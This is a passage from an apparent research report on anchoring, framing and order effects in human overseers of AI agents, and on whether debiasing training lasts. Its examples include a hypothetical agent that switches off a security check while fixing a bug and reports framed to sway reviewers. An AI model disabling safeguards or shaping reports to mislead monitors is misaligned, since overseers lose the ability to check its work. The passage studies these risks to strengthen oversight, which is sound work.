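Other researchers have tried to teach people to resist anchoring before they see any particular number. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a 30-minute training video and a computer game lasting about an hour. The video explained anchoring and two other biases, gave examples and suggested strategies such as considering alternative anchors. In the game, players made judgments that tend to bring out these biases, were told how biased their answers were, and got more practice if they kept making the same mistakes.

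In the experiment that covered anchoring, 238 people completed the training and tests in the laboratory. Anchoring fell by 0.70 standard deviations after the game and 0.80 after the video. Twelve weeks later, among the 192 who took a follow-up test online, the reductions were still 0.63 and 0.66. The game had no advantage over the video for anchoring, despite its feedback and practice. Across all three biases together, bias scores fell by 32% after the game and 26% after the video, and by 24% and 19% at the follow-up. (Whether training of this kind carries over to real work is a separate question.)

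Everyone in this experiment received some training, so part of the improvement could have come from taking a similar test twice. The anchoring questions also agreed poorly with one another. Their reliability was between 0.52 and 0.62, and researchers often look for at least 0.7. This matters less for comparing group averages than for scoring individuals, but it would make the test a poor way to decide which overseers need training.

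Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, added the missing comparison group. They assigned 277 people to play the same game, watch the same video, watch another person's screen live as that person played, or take a five-minute break. Those who watched a player could not see or talk to them. People who only took a break did not improve. Anchoring fell by 1.06 standard deviations among those who played, 0.82 among those who watched a player, and 0.81 among those who saw the video. (These figures divide by the spread of individual changes, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.) Players improved significantly more than people who saw the video, but those who watched a player did not differ significantly from either group.

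People also gained about as much from watching a badly biased player as from watching a good one. A developer could therefore train a room of overseers by having them watch one colleague work through the exercises, and wouldn't need to choose someone who does them well. However, Yoon and colleagues tested people only on the day of the training, so their experiment does not show whether the benefit of watching lasts.

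Yoon and colleagues' scoring makes their results harder to apply to oversight. On the numerical questions, which made up 14 of the 18 on each test, an answer equal to the anchor scored 0 and a correct answer scored 1. Suppose the anchor is 500 and the truth is 250. An estimate of 300 scores 0.8, because it is four-fifths of the way from the anchor to the truth. But an estimate of 50 scores 1, because answers that overshot the truth counted as unbiased. Someone who had learned only to move a long way from any number they were shown would do very well on this test.

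Overseers need to resist misleading numbers and still use accurate ones. In two other experiments in the same paper, Yoon and colleagues taught people to move towards an adviser's number by averaging it with their own estimate. This training could also make people more accurate when an algorithm had chosen the advice so that averaging would produce a better answer.

### Divided attention and extreme numbers

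*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also found that debiasing reduced anchoring, which supports the results above with a larger sample. People who felt they knew more about a subject anchored less, although the researchers could not assign knowledge at random. Anchors had weaker effects when they were less informative about the true answer and stronger effects when they were more extreme. Anchoring increased under cognitive load, when something else took up part of people's attention as they judged. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reported similar results for load and debiasing.

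If the load result holds, a reviewer who approves an agent's requests while writing code and answering messages will rely more on the agent's figures than they would in a quiet test. Laboratory results could then overstate how well trained people resist anchoring at work, and adding more approvals could undo some of the training's benefit. Developers could respond by limiting how many agents one person supervises, or by setting aside time only for review.

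However, the 2024 replications by Röseler and colleagues found no evidence that load affected anchoring. The metastudy is about three times as large, which gives it somewhat more weight, but the question is still open. The metastudy interprets the overall pattern as fitting adjustment better than selective accessibility, even though the time-limit experiments found no sign of the adjustment process. This may mean that divided attention matters more than a lack of time. Reducing reviewers' workload is sensible in any case, since it would also ease approval fatigue.

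The result for extreme anchors means that overseers can't assume that an absurd figure won't influence them. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer describe an experiment in which people gave higher estimates of Gandhi's age after considering whether he had lived to 140. One possible defence is to show other numbers next to the model's. Palo Alto University quotes a passage from a meta-analysis of legal decisions which suggests that several prominent numbers weaken the effect of any one anchor. The passage proposes showing the average award in similar cases. A review tool could likewise show how many defects reviewers usually find in programs of the same size, using records that the model did not write. According to the same passage, data on debiasing in legal decisions are still scarce.

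### How much anchoring remains

The coding agent's two notes led reviewers to estimate 180 and 300 defects, which gives an anchoring index of 0.30. Reducing the effect by a third, as in the email task, would lower the index to 0.20 and the gap between the estimates from 120 defects to 80. If both groups moved equally, their estimates would be 200 and 280. Halving the effect, slightly more than Nagtegaal and colleagues achieved with performance ratings, would lower the index to 0.15 and the gap to 60, with estimates of 210 and 270.

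Suppose the team sends a program back for more work whenever a reviewer expects more than 250 defects. Before training, the average reviewer passes the program after seeing the low figure and sends it back after seeing the high one. The average reviewer still does this after training has reduced the anchoring effect by a third, or even by half. The training changes the verdict only for reviewers whose estimates were already close to 250.

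A more extreme figure could also cancel the improvement. With an index of 0.20, two notes would have to differ by 600 defects instead of 400 to produce the original gap of 120, assuming the index stayed the same over the wider range. Changing "about 500" to "about 700" would be enough. If reviewers become harder to sway, training an AI on their approval could favour reports with more extreme figures, as long as reviewers still find them believable.

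| Result | Intervention | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Works, but leaves much of the effect | Giving two reasons against the number | Reduced the gap by 31% and 47% in Nagtegaal and colleagues; people knew which way to argue |
| Works, but leaves much of the effect | Training game or video | Reductions of 0.63 to 0.66 standard deviations after 12 weeks in Morewedge and colleagues |
| Works when tested the same day | Watching someone else play the game | Reduction of 0.82 standard deviations in Yoon and colleagues |
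| Works partly or uncertain | Prizes for accuracy | Little or no effect in the metastudy; may help when people can work out the answer |
| Works partly or uncertain | Undivided attention | Load increased anchoring in the metastudy, but not in the 2024 replications |
| Works partly or uncertain | Showing other relevant numbers | Promising in legal decisions, with few data |
| Fails | Warnings | No reduction in Wilson and colleagues or in later replications |
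| Fails | More time | No effect in four studies by Röseler and colleagues |

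## Which interventions reduce framing and order effects?

An overseer can point to a number they distrust, but the influence of order and wording is harder to notice. Several simple procedures, including reviewing earlier judgments and deciding in a group, have removed order effects in professional auditors. The evidence on framing is weaker because asking people to explain their choices removed framing effects in only some experiments, and most participants were students or members of the public.

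### The belief-adjustment model

Most research on order effects in auditing builds on a model that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In this model, people hold a current belief and adjust it after each piece of evidence:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the item − reference point)

When someone judges whether a claim is true, their belief is scored from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and each item of evidence has a strength between −1 and +1. The reference point is 0, so evidence for the claim raises belief and evidence against it lowers belief. Negative items are weighted by the old belief, and positive items by one minus the old belief. People who are nearly convinced therefore react strongly to evidence against the claim and hardly at all to more evidence for it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) describe this as a contrast or surprise effect in *Information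 Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*.

Take the agent that fixed a bug but also switched off a security check. Suppose a monitor starts at 0.5 on the claim that the change is safe to approve, and that the fix has a strength of +0.5 and the missing security check −0.5. If the report opens with the fix, the monitor's belief moves like this:

after the fix: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

after the security check: 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.5) = 0.375

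If the report opens with the security check, the same two facts lead somewhere else:

after the security check: 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25

after the fix: 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625

A monitor who approves anything above 0.5 would reject the change after reading the first report and approve it after reading the other. The gap of 0.25 is the product of the two strengths, ignoring their signs, and doesn't depend on what the monitor believed at the start. Items with strengths of +0.2 and −0.2 would produce a gap of only 0.04, so order matters most when strong evidence conflicts.

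The formula also shows why order has no effect when all the evidence points the same way. Each positive item closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. Starting from 0.5, items of +0.5 and +0.2 lead to 0.8 in either order.

The model's predictions also depend on when people give their judgment. If they judge after every item, mixed evidence should produce recency. If they judge only once, at the end, short and simple material should produce primacy, but complex material, which is long or unfamiliar, should still produce recency. Hogarth and Einhorn reasoned that holding all of the complex material in mind is too demanding, so people go back to updating item by item. A monitor reading an agent's log usually makes a single final judgment about complex material, so the model would predict recency.

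### How well the predictions have held up

The prediction for item-by-item judgment has the most support. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025), Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people the summary of a criminal case, followed by four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Participants who rated the probability of guilt after every item gave final ratings that averaged 67% when the prosecution went last and 48% when the defence did. The order made no significant difference for those who gave ratings only after reading each side's complete set.

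In a follow-up, 93 participants judged the first side's evidence item by item and the other side's as a set. Order again had no significant effect, with averages of 61% and 55%. This suggests that recency came from judging the later evidence piece by piece, not just from its coming later. The result also contradicts the model's prediction that people judging complex material will show recency no matter when they give their answer.

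Other experiments support that prediction. *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment* (Koch, Koehler and Yankova, 2016) tested 253 experienced auditors from a large firm in Germany. The auditors assessed whether a company could stay in business (a going-concern judgment). They gave more weight to later evidence, a recency effect, both when they updated their view after each item and when they could weigh all the evidence together at the end.

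Schillemans (2022), in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, also found a recency effect when people made a single final judgment. Professional regulators and students read 18 pieces of information about a bankrupt organisation, half of them suggesting that its chief executive had mismanaged it. Those who read the incriminating half last thought mismanagement more likely. Students made about twice as many mistakes as regulators in recalling the facts, but the order effect was if anything slightly larger among the regulators. Participants had limited time and could neither take notes nor go back, which makes the task harder than most reviews of AI output.

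Qiao and Lagnado suggest that their case may have been too simple to overload people's memories. If so, waiting until the end to judge should help a monitor with a short report more than one with a log of several hundred steps. Waiting made participants less sensitive to order, but it may also have made them worse at using the evidence. Qiao and Lagnado asked them how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, then applied Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities, to their answers. People who judged item by item gave ratings close to the calculated figures. Among those who judged whole sets, the average rating was 50% when the defence went last, although the figure calculated from their own answers was 63%.

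Recency among auditors is less consistent than the model implies. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, gave auditors two positive and two negative pieces of evidence about a company's internal controls. The auditors showed recency, and those with more experience did not seem to show less of it. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994), by contrast, reports less recency with more experience. Monroe and Ng, in *An examination of order effects in auditors' inherent risk assessments*, found no order effect among 70 auditors. Trotman and Wright, reviewing this literature in 2000, called the results mixed. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, point out that most studies vary one factor at a time and so miss how factors combine, which is one reason the differences are hard to explain.

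The model also leaves out what people think of the source. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. A contestant with a known interest in one answer could see all the sticks and chose one to show them. About two-thirds of participants expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence available. When these people saw a stick that only weakly supported the contestant's side, their belief in that side averaged 35 out of 100, below the neutral 50. The other participants stayed at 50.

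In the belief-adjustment model, weak support can only raise belief, because the reference point is 0. But the people in this experiment reasoned that a motivated contestant with stronger evidence would have presented it. A monitor who thinks an agent is arguing for approval may likewise infer from a weak opening claim that the agent has nothing stronger, but will not if they treat the report as a neutral record.

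People who work with AI often judge it one task at a time, since they see it succeed at one and fail at the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a study in which people judging a series of outcomes gave too much weight to the latest one, and suggests that repeated work with AI could have the same effect. A monitor's trust in an agent might then depend too much on how the agent's last task went. But in the experiment with Amazon products, AI-written summaries moved opinions more when people read them first, so overseers can't correct for order just by discounting whatever came last.

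### When accountability helps

Kennedy, in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (1993), argued that accountability, which means making people justify their judgments, reduces only biases that come from too little effort. People weigh the effort of thinking against benefits such as being right and being able to defend a decision. Accountability raises those benefits, so people think harder. But it doesn't change their knowledge, memory or information, so it should do little about biases that come from those.

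Kennedy classed recency among the biases that effort can fix. Her example of a bias that effort won't fix was the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what someone without that knowledge would think. For instance, a reviewer who has heard that a program later crashed may find it hard to judge how visible the fault was beforehand. Kennedy therefore predicted that accountability would reduce recency but not the curse of knowledge.

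Both predictions held for MBA students. Accountability eliminated recency among them but didn't reduce the curse of knowledge, and it didn't reduce the curse of knowledge in professional auditors either. The auditors showed no recency even without the extra accountability, so their results couldn't show whether accountability reduces it. Kennedy suggested that auditors were already careful because others routinely check their work. That can't be the whole explanation, because Koch and colleagues later found recency in experienced auditors who work under similar checks.

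Koch and colleagues support the idea that effort matters. They measured each auditor's scepticism with a 30-item questionnaire. When evidence arrived one piece at a time, auditors who scored higher on the parts about examining evidence, such as having a questioning mind and suspending judgment, showed less recency. When all the evidence was available together, the more sceptical auditors put in more effort, which reduced their recency. A developer could use such a questionnaire to help choose monitors. But the researchers could not assign scepticism at random, so the result doesn't show that training people to be sceptical would have the same effect.

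If anchoring comes from the information that a number brings to mind, Kennedy's distinction would also explain why prizes for accuracy do so little to reduce it. It is less clear how the distinction applies to the philosophers whose order effects persisted despite a delay and instructions to reflect. Perhaps judging one trolley case changes what comes to mind in the next, which would put their order effect among the biases that effort can't fix. But it is easy to classify biases this way after seeing the results. Kennedy's experiment is more convincing because she made her predictions beforehand, although she tested only two biases.

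Accountability has to be noticeable to work. Schillemans told some of the regulators and students in the bankruptcy experiments that others would assess their judgments, but many missed or ignored the message, and it had no effect. In another experiment, with 85 judges and other legal professionals, some participants expected to explain their judgment face to face to peers and professors. They recalled more of the evidence and made fewer errors, but were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other in their written reasons. According to the paper's abstract, accountability also prevents recency effects, but the results it gives for this group concern effort, recall, errors and reasoning style.

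The timing of accountability also matters. Schillemans adapted a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock in which students judged a murder suspect and gave more weight to the evidence they read first. Telling the students before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their judgment removed this primacy effect. Telling them afterwards did not, presumably because they had already formed an impression. A reviewer who learns only after reading an agent's report that someone will question the decision may likewise put extra effort into defending their initial judgment.

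Accountability can also push judgments towards what the audience wants. In *An examination of the effects of accountability*, senior audit managers decided how to report ambiguous cases without knowing what their superiors thought. The managers who were accountable gave answers closer to the views they thought their superiors held. Monitors who have to justify every rejection to a manager with a launch date to meet may become both more thorough and more willing to approve. Having them answer to someone with no stake in the launch would reduce this pressure.

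What people have to account for also matters. *An accountability framework for financial statement auditors* observes that regulators mostly penalise auditors for bad outcomes and pay less attention to how they reached their judgments. That approach would work badly for AI oversight because monitors rarely learn what they missed. A reviewer could instead ask the monitor which evidence counted against approval and how much weight it received, for any decision, whether or not a fault came to light.

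### Reviewing earlier judgments, documenting and working in groups

Some remedies change the procedure instead of relying on people to try harder. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, studied going-concern judgments by staff auditors, who do much of the initial work on an audit. The auditors showed recency, but a simple self-review technique eliminated it. Auditors who used the technique were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their own judgment of the company. Ashton and Kennedy point out that senior auditors rely on what staff auditors write, so an order effect in the staff auditors' work can carry through to the final opinion. The same could happen where junior monitors decide which of an agent's actions a senior engineer sees.

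Written records may work in a similar way. In *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment*, Cushing and Ahlawat (1996) reported that recency bias fell when auditors documented their judgments. To write down their reasons, auditors have to return to evidence they have begun to forget, which recency bias leads them to underweight.

However, recording an early conclusion can itself influence later judgments. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict partway through, and that verdict affected their final one. A review form should therefore have people return to the evidence as well as to their previous rating. In the case of the agent that switched off a security check, the reviewer would list both the fix and the missing check before giving a final answer, regardless of how the report arranged them.

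Working in groups also seems to reduce order effects, though less reliably. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003) found recency effects in experienced auditors who decided alone, but not in those who decided in groups. Reckers and colleagues tested 99 audit seniors, some of whom had help from a group, on cases with stronger or weaker signs of fraud. With group help, order effects disappeared when the signs were strong but persisted when they were weak. This is discouraging for monitors because they most need help with cases that look harmless.

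In *Analyzing the recency effects on long series audit information*, 81 accounting students made better decisions after a group discussion if they had read the evidence one piece at a time. Discussion did not correct the recency effect in students who had received all the evidence at once, with the positive items before the negative ones. A group can correct its members only if they disagree, and people who have all read the same agent's report in the same order may share the same bias. Research is also limited, since only two of the 100 experiments that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed tested ways to improve group decisions.

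Teaching people to assess evidence better has been less successful. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) trained participants to understand the task as fully as possible and to evaluate each piece of evidence. The participants still showed significant recency. The effect was larger when conflicting items were further apart in value, as the model predicts. But the difference in value also mattered when both items pointed the same way, where the model predicts no order effect. If that is right, readers could judge even a report containing only good news more favorably if it ends with its best result.

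Fasolo and colleagues list a 1995 study by Kennedy among the experiments that prompt people to argue against their first belief. If her distinction is correct, such prompts are a natural next step, because counterarguments give people new material to think about, which accountability alone doesn't.

### Remedies for framing effects

Experts also need help resisting framing effects. The doctors' and philosophers' choices changed with the wording, and Haryanto (2018), in *Pengaruh Framing dan Urutan Bukti Terhadap Audit Judgment*, found that framing influenced the judgments of 120 auditors at Indonesia's state audit board.

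The most common remedy is to have people write a rationale for their choice. Miller and Fagley (1991) found that the framing effect disappeared when people had to give a rationale, and Sieck and Yates (1997) found that writing about decisions reduced it. But when LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) asked people to justify their choices, framing influenced them as much as before. People who enjoy effortful thinking were just as susceptible to framing as others when each person saw only one version of a problem. A monitor who has to write down reasons for approval may therefore end up justifying whatever the agent's wording suggested.

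A more structured form of this is to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option before choosing. Almashat and colleagues (2008) tried it with medical decisions, such as choosing between surgery and radiation, and the framing effect disappeared. The list probably has an advantage over a general rationale because it makes people think about deaths when the description mentions only survivors. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical treatment choices, and doctors might gain less because they already know the disadvantages.

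Warnings have worked better against framing than against anchoring. Cheng and Wu (2010) found that a mild warning reduced framing effects only for people who felt involved in the decision, while others needed a strong one. Monitors who have approved hundreds of routine requests are probably more like the less involved group, and they would soon get used to a strong warning on every screen.

In 1999, Hodgkinson and colleagues had students, and then senior managers at a bank, draw a diagram of causes and consequences before making a business decision. The framing effect disappeared in both groups. Wright and Goodwin replied in 2002 that telling people with managerial experience to think harder could also remove the effect, so the diagrams may be unnecessary. That is hard to reconcile with the results for philosophers. Managers may find more to think about in a realistic business case than philosophers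 do in a short problem about a disease, but nobody has compared the two directly.

None of these experiments had security engineers or other specialists judge an AI system's account of its own work, and none measured whether the remedy improved decisions. When two wordings lead to different choices, at least some of the choices must depend on the wording, but a remedy could remove the difference by leading both groups to choose the worse option.

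### What overseers can do alone

Training can teach overseers the habit of considering the opposite frame, but this only works when a report gives enough information to construct one. An overseer who reads that a program "passes 97 of 100 tests" can work out that it failed three. "97 tests passed" omits the total, and "handles nearly all inputs correctly" gives no numbers, so in those cases the overseer needs the missing information from another source, such as a test log that the agent did not write.

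A tool that displays both frames solves this problem, but the frame people see first can still influence their answer. LeBoeuf and Shafir found that when the same people answered both versions of a problem, those who enjoy thinking hard were more consistent. But people can be consistent by sticking with their answer to the first version, as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants partly did. Showing passes and failures side by side in one table should work better than showing them one after the other, though a reader still has to look at one of them first.

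Order effects are harder for a reader to undo alone, because a first reading can't be repeated. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* recommends the time-reversal heuristic, which is to ask what one would have concluded had the results arrived in the opposite order. Students and academics in that study judged an effect after reading about an original experiment and a replication, and they put more weight on whichever result came last. A monitor who has just read about a successful fix could imagine having learned of the missing security check last. Only someone who controls the display can actually change the order of the evidence, and they could also give different reviewers different orders.

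Overseers could use self-review, documentation and lists of pros and cons on any report, because these techniques don't need a second version of the evidence. But researchers told participants in the experiments to use them, so the results don't show whether overseers would do so on their own, late in a day of approvals. The closest evidence comes from Koch and colleagues, who found that sceptical auditors showed less recency bias without any special instruction, but those auditors were already inclined to question what they read.

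## Does debiasing training last and carry over to real work?

Training helps overseers only if they still use it weeks later (retention) and on material unlike the exercises (transfer). Across dozens of trials with students, teaching people about biases has had a small average effect, and it is unclear how much of it persists outside the classroom. A few studies found larger effects that lasted for months, or that appeared when people did not know they were being tested, but these studies mostly covered biases other than anchoring, framing and order effects.

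### What the reviews found

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, collected 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. They pooled 160 results from 41 studies and found that trained students did better than untrained ones by 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, about 60% of trained students do better than the average untrained student (56% to 65% across the interval), compared with 50% if training had no effect.

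The true effect may be smaller still. Swaryandini and colleagues rated every study as having an unclear or high risk of bias, so flaws in how researchers ran or reported the studies could have distorted the results. They also saw some risk that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished.

Some biases are harder to reduce than others. The review found little success with the representativeness heuristic, which means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, by two of the reviewers, says confirmation bias was "almost impossible to budge", while overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. *Change my mind* (2025), a University of Queensland press release about the review, suggests that people are overconfident because they tend to remember the times they were right, since nobody tells them about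 the times they were wrong. Monitors who never hear about the faults they missed may become overconfident for the same reason.

Games did better than lectures, and lessons on several biases did better than lessons on one. Michael Noetel, one of the reviewers, told EducationHQ that the classic university lecture was almost the worst case, because students make no judgments and get no feedback. Games did well because players constantly make judgments, and Noetel thinks other exercises that require this should work too. Other differences between the trials may explain part of this pattern. Still, a developer with an hour to train overseers should probably use it for practice cases with known answers rather than slides about biases.

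Few researchers have checked whether the benefits last. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for experiments that measured a bias at least two weeks after training (retention) or tested people in realistic conditions without their knowledge (transfer). Of the 52 studies they screened, 12 qualified. All 12 tested retention, but only one also tested transfer. Eleven used games or videos, often against the same few biases. Most found that games still had an effect at the later test and worked better than videos.

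Korteling and colleagues describe two studies by Clegg and colleagues that show why trainees should be tested again weeks after training. In the first, a game reduced confirmation bias both immediately and eight weeks later, while a professionally made video did not reduce it at all. In the second, a game and a video both reduced projection bias, the assumption that other people think and feel as oneself does, but only the game still had an effect after 12 weeks. Playing the game twice was no better than playing it once when trainees were tested the same day, but it was better 12 weeks later. A developer who tested overseers only on the day of training could therefore choose a method that wears off, or wrongly conclude that a repeat session adds nothing.

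Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. Fasolo and colleagues reviewed 100 experiments, of which 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture (changing how options are presented) and six combined them. Only five of the debiasing experiments took place in the field, compared with 22 of those on choice architecture. The debiasing experiments were also much smaller, with 232 participants on average instead of 2,254. Debiasing may work as well in practice as choice architecture, but researchers have tested it in the field much less often, and the review found no direct comparison of the two.

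### An unannounced test

Daniel Kahneman doubted that training would help people outside the classroom. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024), he said that long training might teach people to reason when prompted, but that "the world doesn't provide cues". Overseers reading an agent's report also get no reminder to consider the opposite.

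*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested this objection on graduate business students in France. The school offered them a detective game, played for 80 to 100 minutes, that teaches about confirmation bias and two other biases. Players make decisions that tend to bring out the biases, then see how biased they were and do practice problems. For example, they learn that to test whether honey made a cake turn out well, they should bake it again without the honey. Similarly, a red-teamer who thinks a safety instruction made a model refuse a request could remove the instruction and try again.

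The students also solved a business case in one of their regular courses. A different member of staff assigned it, and nobody mentioned any link to the game. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The head of a racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. One chart shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and seems inconclusive. Another, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Together they show that the engine will almost certainly fail. A monitor who studies only the occasions when an agent caused trouble could miss a pattern, just as a student who looks only at the first chart could.

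The 182 students who happened to play the game before they saw the case formed the trained group, and the 108 who played it afterward formed the untrained group. Of the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the trained ones. That is a difference of 13.4 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 19%. The original article gave the reduction as 29%, and the 2024 article repeated that figure. The journal's current abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19%, which appears to correct an arithmetic slip and not the data. Because the sample is small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 24 points.

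Students picked their own sessions, so better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. The trained group did score higher on a short test of how readily people question their first answer, but the result held when the researchers controlled for this difference, grades and admission test scores. It also held among the 50 students who played within a day of the case. Of these, 50% of those who played before the case chose to race, compared with 86% of those who played after it. Sellier and colleagues had not preregistered their analysis, though, and the students had no real money at stake.

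The experiment doesn't show whether the benefit had faded about six or seven weeks after training. Among students who had trained up to 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained about six or seven weeks earlier. Sellier and colleagues report that this difference was not significant. But the group tested after the longer delay had only 57 students, and the 9-point gap between them and the untrained students could also be due to chance.

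It is also uncertain what the training changed. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more arguments against it. Their answers also paid no more attention to temperature, the fact that decided the case. They may have weighed the evidence better or just become more cautious. It is hard to tell which, because withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the right one. Sellier and colleagues found that the trained students were less confident, but that this did not explain their choices. A second case in which racing was right would have helped separate the two explanations. The difference matters for oversight because more cautious overseers will block more harmless actions as well as more harmful ones.

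### National risk analysts

The same kind of training has also worked on professionals, which matters because business students are not experts. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied analysts at a conference for people who assess one European country's risks of war, floods, pandemics and other disasters. Seventy-one analysts took part and 56 gave usable answers, which was more than half of all such analysts in the country. The researchers compared them with 116 master's students.

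The training took about 40 minutes. Participants heard a 15-minute lecture on biases and then worked through the racing case as a group. Before and after the training, they answered questions that tested whether they would look for evidence against a hypothesis or only for evidence that fitted it. Some questions were about national risks and others were not.

Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups, on both kinds of question. The analysts showed less of it than the students even before training, including on questions outside their field. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and earlier knowledge of biases. Experts compared better with non-experts here than in the studies of philosophers, judges and doctors. After training, the analysts still gave the biased answer to more than a third of the questions.

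Everyone received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the first set of questions. Practice is a less likely explanation, though, because people in the earlier experiment by Yoon and colleagues who only took a break between two similar tests did not improve. A bigger limitation is that the second test came straight after the lesson, in the same room. The experiment shows that experts can learn from a short course, but it did not test whether they use what they learned the next time they assess a flood risk.

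These results seem to conflict with the review's finding that training hardly reduces confirmation bias. The teaching method may explain part of the conflict, since the detective game offers practice and feedback, while many of the trials in the review used other methods. But the analysts improved after a lecture and one group exercise, so the use of games can't fully explain it. Scopelliti and Morewedge worked on both of the successful studies, which makes tests by other researchers especially valuable. Clegg's team and another team found that games reduced confirmation bias for eight weeks, but neither used a hidden test.

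### The bias blind spot

Heerma van Voss and colleagues also measured the bias blind spot, people's tendency to think they are less biased than others. Participants compared themselves with the average person on a scale from −6 to 6, where positive scores meant they thought they were less biased. The training lowered the scores slightly, but analysts and students both averaged around 1 or higher before and after it.

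The usual explanation is that people judge others by what they do but judge themselves by looking inward, where they find a conclusion that seems reasonable and no trace of how they reached it. A monitor who approved an agent's program after reading a flattering summary remembers thinking the program looked sound, but doesn't remember the summary's wording affecting that judgment. The estate agents who were sure they had ignored the asking price were likewise unaware of its effect on them.

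People's opinions of how biased they were did not predict how biased they were. In both groups, the correlation between the blind spot and confirmation bias was close to zero. Nor did the people whose blind spot shrank after training tend to be the ones whose confirmation bias shrank. Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite earlier research which found that intelligence was unrelated to the blind spot and that thinking skill did not reduce it.

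A developer therefore needs to test overseers, rather than ask them, to find out who needs training and whether a course has worked. The blind spot may also keep overseers from using what they have learned, because someone who feels unbiased has little reason to stop and list objections. Such people may skip voluntary courses, so requiring a list of objections on the review form would be safer than relying on each overseer to notice when to make one. Colleagues could also check one another's decisions, since people notice bias more easily in others.

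### A semester of practice

The longest-lasting effects come from a university course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway) compared 113 students in critical thinking classes with 284 in other philosophy classes at the same university. The course taught five rules, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation alone and ignoring money already spent when making a decision (the sunk cost rule).

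Students first met an easy case that led them to accept a rule, such as someone who blames chocolate for acne after eating one candy bar. For the rest of the semester they worked on harder cases, mixed with problems about other rules, so they had to work out which rule applied. A student might see that capital punishment and an exercise programme raise the same question about cause and correlation. Bishop and colleagues suspect that people often know the right rule but fail to notice when it applies. If so, varied practice could address Kahneman's worry about missing cues.

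At the start and end of the semester, students rated how strong a reason some facts gave for a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). The facts gave little or no support, so lower ratings were better. For the sunk cost rule, the average rating fell from 5.37 to 1.41 in the trained group and stayed at about 5.5 in the other group. Ratings improved for four of the five rules, with effects of 0.91 to 2.01 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.26 in the review. The fifth rule concerned the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely, and most students already got that question right.

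Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions on the same rules. The trained students still did better, but the gap between the groups had narrowed:

| Rule | Gap at the end of the course | Gap 16 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Don't infer a cause from correlation alone | 1.94 | 1.59 |
| Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones | 2.82 | 1.07 |
| Ignore costs that can't be recovered | 3.84 | 2.31 |
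| Compare an option with its best alternative | 3.06 | 2.63 |

The gaps are differences in average rating on the seven-point scale among the 94 students who took all three tests. On unrecoverable costs, the gap was already 0.80 before the course. The final test used new questions, so some of the change may reflect their difficulty rather than forgetting.

Only 28 of the 94 had taken the course, so the long-term results cover only a quarter of the trained students, and those may have been the most enthusiastic. Students chose their own classes, and one of the researchers taught the course. Each test had one question per rule, and the final test used the same format as the earlier ones. Researchers still don't know whether the students apply the rules when reading a news story or deciding whether to leave a failing project.

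Unlike the racing case, the study by Bishop and colleagues also included two arguments in which the facts did support the conclusion. After the course, the trained students rated these almost as highly as before, so they had learned to tell good arguments from bad ones rather than simply becoming harder to convince. They were somewhat more sceptical of the good arguments than the other students were, though, and Bishop and colleagues aren't sure whether this is excessive doubt or healthy caution. A test for overseers likewise needs to include some reports that deserve approval.

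John Sweller, an educational psychologist, disputes that such general skills exist, arguing in EducationHQ that people can think critically about a subject only because they know a lot about it. The course is some evidence against this view, since its students applied the same rules to crime policy, money and sport without specialist knowledge of any of them. But a reviewer who knows that correlation doesn't prove causation still needs to know about software to think of another explanation for why a program's tests passed. General training should therefore supplement expertise in the system under review rather than replace it.

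### Which biases the training covered

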